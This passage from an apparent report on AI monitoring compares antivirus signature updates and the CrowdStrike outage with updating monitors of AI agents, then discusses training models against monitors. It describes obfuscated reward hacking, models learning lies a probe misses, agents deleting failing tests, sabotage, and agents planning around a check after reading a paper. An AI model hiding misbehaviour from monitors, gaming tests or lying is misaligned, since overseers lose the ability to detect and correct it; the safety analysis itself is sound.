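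A developer may also have too few reviewers to act on the result of the calculation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore counts each request for human attention against a limited budget. A developer with enough staff for 100 reviews a day could save those reviews for the most suspicious runs and use automatic blocks where the evidence is weaker.

Blocking has another drawback if the agent is misaligned, because the agent can learn from each refusal what the monitor catches. Anthropic tells its agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. A misaligned agent might ignore that instruction, so the limit on repeated blocks is useful even though it will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

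## Updating a detector after something new is caught

Antivirus products have never caught all new malware, so their makers relied on learning quickly from the first victims. Once somebody had found a new virus, a company could protect its other customers within days, and in later years within hours or minutes. AI developers can also update their monitors after an incident. Unlike antivirus companies, they can retrain the model that misbehaved, but if they train it on what the monitor caught, it may learn to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

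### From the first victim to other customers

An update begins when someone finds a suspicious file and sends it to an antivirus company. An analyst works out what the file does, the company writes a signature or rule for it, and customers download the update. In the mid-1990s, companies had time for this. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) reported in *Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective* that three or four new viruses appeared each day, but that a virus took months or years to become widespread. Fewer than 10% of known viruses had ever caused an incident on the several hundred thousand computers they monitored.

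Their work also explains why protection didn't have to be complete. In their model, a virus can spread widely only if infected computers infect others faster than people find and clean them. Suppose an infected computer passes the virus on once every ten days. If people take 20 days to clean each computer, each one infects two others on average and the virus spreads. If an update cuts the cleaning time to eight days, each one infects only 0.8 others, and the outbreak dies out even though many computers are still unprotected.

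Antivirus companies had much less time to respond once viruses spread by email. IBM's researchers therefore built an "immune system" that needed no analyst for most viruses. When heuristics on a customer's computer flagged a file, the antivirus product could send an encrypted copy to IBM. Software there used the decoy programs described earlier to extract a signature, then tested it before sending out the update. The analysis took less than two minutes for most viruses that infected program files.

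IBM licensed the system to Symantec. In ESJ's *IBM, Symantec Team Automates Anti-Virus Efforts* (1999), IBM's Steve White describes the old approach as a "barn full" of experts taking viruses apart by hand, which broke down as infections increased. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Virus Busters* reports that Symantec's staff took six hours to produce a cure for the Melissa virus in March 1999 and that IBM's system could do it in 40 minutes.

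Automation sped up the analysis, but the system still had to detect a virus before it could analyse it. IBM estimated in 1997 that its heuristics would detect about 99% of new viruses in program files but only 65% of new macro viruses, then a recent type.

No company receives every new virus first, so competing antivirus companies exchanged samples. VirusTotal, launched in 2004, made this routine. Anyone can upload a suspicious file, and the service shares it with antivirus companies, so a company whose product missed the file can analyse it. Criminals who tested their malware on VirusTotal therefore risked giving the companies a sample. Private services such as AVCheck, described earlier, let criminals test malware without sharing it with those companies.

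### How long attacks went unnoticed

A fast update helps only after somebody has noticed the attack. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured how long it took to notice zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws that nobody has publicly disclosed. They took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and searched the download records of 11 million computers for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before the flaw it exploited was disclosed, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

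They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in this way between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously linked 11 of them to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days and a median of eight months. In a later summary, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) advise treating these durations as lower bounds, because some attacks may have begun before the records did.

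For 15 of the 18 flaws, attackers targeted fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, so people had few chances to notice. But large attacks can also go undetected, as the Conficker worm did for more than two months while it infected about 370,000 machines.

Disclosure also helped attackers. After a flaw was disclosed, the number of malware variants exploiting it rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000, evidently because criminals were learning from the same announcements as antivirus companies.

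The study could not include attacks that nobody ever discovered, and each year it missed about eight zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts already knew about. It also measured the time until each flaw was disclosed, but an antivirus product might have caught some of the files earlier for other reasons.

More recent figures are lower but measure something different. Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that in the cases it investigated in 2024, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 11 days. Many of those cases involved ransomware, whose operators reveal the break-in when they demand payment. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may still go undetected for much longer.

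An AI developer can also take weeks to understand what it has found. A team at OpenAI noticed agents' messages in May 2026, but the company didn't connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until 55 days later.

### A faulty update on eight million computers

Updating a detector quickly leaves less time to find mistakes in the update. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules that crashed Windows. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems began restarting repeatedly.

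Part of CrowdStrike's EDR sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it detect malware that starts early, but an error there can crash the whole computer. The company sends out behavioural rules as separate files, so it can respond to a new attack without replacing the sensor.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an error in a kind of rule the company added in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition of these rules listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The error did no harm at first because the early rules, including those in the tests, all accepted any value for the 21st input. One of the July rules required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

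CrowdStrike's automatic check for faulty rules also assumed there would be 21 inputs. Several earlier rules of the same kind had worked in real use, which probably made the next one look safe. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check that an input exists before reading it. It also began testing every new rule inside the component that runs it, and hired two outside firms to review the code. Perhaps most usefully, it now releases each rule in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and withdraws the rule if that group has crashes or a sudden rise in false alarms. Customers can also choose when and where to install new rules.

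If a company sent an update to 1% of its customers and waited an hour before sending it to the rest, a fault like CrowdStrike's would crash about 80,000 computers instead of 8 million. The other 99% would get protection an hour later, which matters little against an attack that has already run for months but could matter a lot against a fast-spreading worm.

AI developers could also stage their updates by first letting a new monitor record its alarms without stopping any agents, as Anthropic did when it tried its newer classifiers on real requests. This would reveal excessive false alarms before they interrupted anyone's work. But if the new monitor is meant to catch an agent leaking passwords, the developer may have to use it immediately and accept some interruptions.

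### What one catch can tell an AI developer

All copies of a model have the same weights, so if an agent deletes a failing test in one run, other copies are likely to do the same in similar situations. The developer can search old transcripts for the same conduct, rerun the situation to see how often it happens, and add the new examples to its monitor. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the updated monitor can cover every run without customers having to install anything. The developer can't do this for models with downloadable weights, because other people run those copies.

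Large numbers of runs also make a first catch more likely. If an agent sabotages one run in 10,000 and its developer handles a million runs a day, there are about 100 cases of sabotage a day. Even a monitor that catches 5% of them has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one in a day (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), if its misses are independent. But more runs don't help if the monitor can't detect that kind of sabotage at all.

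A virus reached few computers at first, so antivirus companies could often protect most customers before it arrived. A model's flaw, however, is in every copy from the day of release. The situation that triggers the misbehaviour may be rare, but a sudden change, such as giving all agents a new tool, could trigger it in many copies at once.

The developer must also be able to recover from the first failure. A virus might destroy the first victims' files, but the antivirus company could still analyse the virus and protect everyone else. If an agent's first serious act of sabotage disables the monitoring or destroys the only records, the developer may have nothing to learn from. Catching minor misconduct early is valuable partly because developers can recover from it.

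Bilge and Dumitras could date attacks only because Symantec had kept download records from before anybody knew which files were malicious. A developer similarly needs to keep transcripts that looked harmless at the time. Storing all the activations would take far too much space, but a developer that also keeps the exact model can recompute them from the transcripts and test a new probe on old runs. Some of the evidence will be gone, though, if the developer has promised customers to delete their conversations.

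### What AI developers share

AI developers have fewer ways to share examples than antivirus companies. They sometimes publish accounts of incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but these appear weeks or months later and contain few complete transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its member companies had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the companies have shared.

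Governments have begun to encourage more incident sharing. The G7 discussed it during its AI talks in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that participants in talks in Paris supported faster alerts about serious incidents.

On 9 November 2026 the French presidency published Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits its signatories to sharing such alerts. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed it. The text argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The Dutch government also published it as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

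The commitment is weak in practice. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks means of enforcement. It sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Axios reported in September 2026 that the US had separately announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help the two governments avoid misunderstandings during a crisis, but it isn't designed to supply monitors with examples.

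An alert contains much less than a malware sample. When VirusTotal passes on a file, the companies that receive it can run it, take it apart and test their products on it. An alert that another company's agent has sabotaged its work may not contain enough detail to test a monitor. To run that test, other developers would need the transcript, or at least the task, the tools and a description of what the agent did. To use the example with a probe, a developer would also have to run the example through its own model.

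Antivirus companies also had less reason than AI developers to keep their samples secret. Other people had written the malware, and finding it first made a company look good. An AI incident usually exposes a fault in the developer's own product, and the transcript may contain customers' data or commercial secrets. Developers could remove this information or rebuild the incident with invented data, but either would take time and might remove what a monitor needs to recognise.

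Publishing everything also carries a risk. Future models may train on accounts of how monitors work and what those monitors missed, much as criminals learned from disclosed software flaws. In July 2026, the agents at OpenAI had read a paper about their test and planned around a check they wrongly expected. Sharing complete examples privately between developers would reduce this risk, but independent researchers would have less to study.

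### Training a model on its monitor's verdicts

Training a model against its monitor can have the same effect as testing malware against antivirus products. If each alarm lowers the model's reward, the model might stop misbehaving, or it might misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested the effect of training a model against a monitor in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). According to Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), the monitor read the model's chain of thought during training and penalised any plan to cheat. The model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed this or triggered the monitor, which is called obfuscated reward hacking.

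Cundy and Gleave studied when training with a lie detector produces honesty and when it produces better-hidden lies. They created about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI system whether anything unusual has happened. The system has records of recommending unsuitable material to children, but in the deceptive answer it denies that anything went wrong.

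The researchers trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They simulated people who preferred a lie unless the probe exposed it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. They converted these values into the probability that a person would choose the lie over the truth:

*P*(lie) = e^(value of the lie) ÷ (e^(value of the lie) + e^(value of the truth))

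For an undetected lie, the formula gives e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or 73%. For a detected lie, it gives 12%, although the paper states about 5%. Lying was therefore the best strategy for a model that could evade the probe.

The researchers compared two training methods, DPO and GRPO. With DPO, the model learns from pairs of answers written in advance. With GRPO, it writes several answers and learns from the ones that score best, so it can discover lies that the probe misses. The table shows three of the trained models.

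| Training method | Probe's recall during training | Answers that were lies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying jumped to over 85% of the trained models' answers once the probe's recall fell below about 75%, and the probe missed nearly all of these lies. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall.

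Penalising the model for moving too far from its original version also affected how often it lied. When the probe's recall was about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The original model was fairly honest, so the penalty discouraged lying even when the probe didn't.

These results show another drawback of a strict alarm threshold. The probe caught about 91% of lies when set to wrongly flag 1% of honest answers, but only about 68% when set to wrongly flag 0.1%. A developer that chose the stricter threshold to avoid false alarms could end up training the model to lie.

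Many of the lies from the GRPO model in the second row scored higher on the probe than honest answers did, but not high enough to raise an alarm. A lower threshold would have caught them, with more false alarms. The researchers applied the probe to the original model's activations, so a trained model could evade it only through the wording of its answers, not by changing its own internal processing.

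Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and small models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, and saw no clear trend with model size. They recommend training with a detector only if its recall is above 90%, preferring methods like DPO that involve less exploration, keeping the model close to an honest original, and checking the model with a separate monitor not used in training. Developers may find this advice hard to apply, because they use methods like GRPO, which involve more exploration, to make models more capable, and they tend to apply weaker penalties for moving away from the original.

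### Grading the chain of thought by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic have both unintentionally put some pressure on their models' reasoning. During reinforcement learning, other AI models called graders often score a model's work. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some graders had been able to read the chains of thought of models in training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft of OpenAI's account, assesses it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

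OpenAI discovered the problem using a new system that automatically searches training runs for this mistake. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training runs. OpenAI then found that seeing the reasoning had not noticeably changed the graders' scores. A general measure of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning also stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on this measure.

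Redwood Research largely agreed that serious damage was unlikely. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern from the mistake. But the tests could have missed a small, specific effect. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader gave it a low score each time. That would be only 15 in a million of all runs (1.5% × 0.1%). Modern training is so extensive that even this might teach the model not to mention the goal, without changing the general measure.

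The reviewer thought there was roughly a 3% chance that the training had suppressed signs of dangerous goals in this way. OpenAI also ran experiments in which deliberate pressure did not change several features of models' reasoning. All but one of these experiments used more affected examples than any of the released models had. But they tested features such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and a model might learn to stop mentioning a rare goal more quickly than it would learn to change those features.

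Anthropic had made similar mistakes several times. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward signal and affected the models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding an earlier error, which had affected fewer of Opus 4.6's training runs.

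Even without these errors, rewarding a model for harmless-looking answers can change what it writes in its chain of thought, and a new model trained on an older model's output may copy reasoning that already leaves things out. The reviewer of OpenAI's study therefore warns against focusing too much on accidental grading.

### Whether to train on what a monitor catches

The case for training on caught examples is that they reveal a real fault, which users remain exposed to unless it is fixed. Training might also improve the model's behaviour beyond those examples. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, training with an accurate detector produced mostly honest models, even though undetected lies received more reward than the truth.

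The case against using the monitor in training is that this may remove only the misbehaviour the monitor can detect. Suppose a developer's training process has a 50% chance of producing a well-behaved model, a 40% chance of producing one whose misbehaviour the monitor catches, and a 10% chance of producing one whose misbehaviour it misses. If the developer discards every model the monitor catches and starts again, the model it eventually accepts has an 83% chance (50 ÷ 60) of being well behaved and a 17% chance of having hidden misbehaviour.

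The process has made a good model more likely, but it has also raised the chance of hidden misbehaviour from 10% to 17%. Training on the caught examples could do better than starting again if it raised the ratio of good behaviour to hidden misbehaviour. That ratio would have to rise from 5:1 to 9:1 to bring the chance of hidden misbehaviour back to 10%. Training on the examples could also do worse by turning detectable misbehaviour into hidden misbehaviour, as happened with the less accurate detectors in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

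Before training the model on a caught example, a developer can add the example to the monitor's training data, which doesn't reward the model for hiding anything. The developer can also look for the cause of the misbehaviour. Many of the agents in the July 2026 incident had tasks that were probably impossible, so removing impossible tasks from training may do more good than penalising agents for admitting that they intend to cheat. If the developer does train the model on caught examples, penalising harm that the developer can confirm independently, such as a deleted test, is probably safer than penalising suspicious reasoning.

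The developer should also keep at least one monitor out of training, preferably one that relies on different evidence. That monitor can still lose its value if the developer repeatedly picks the model version that triggers the fewest of its alarms, so the developer should consult it sparingly. If training cuts alarms from the monitor used in training by 90% but alarms from the held-out monitor by only 10%, the model has probably learned to avoid the training monitor more than to behave well.
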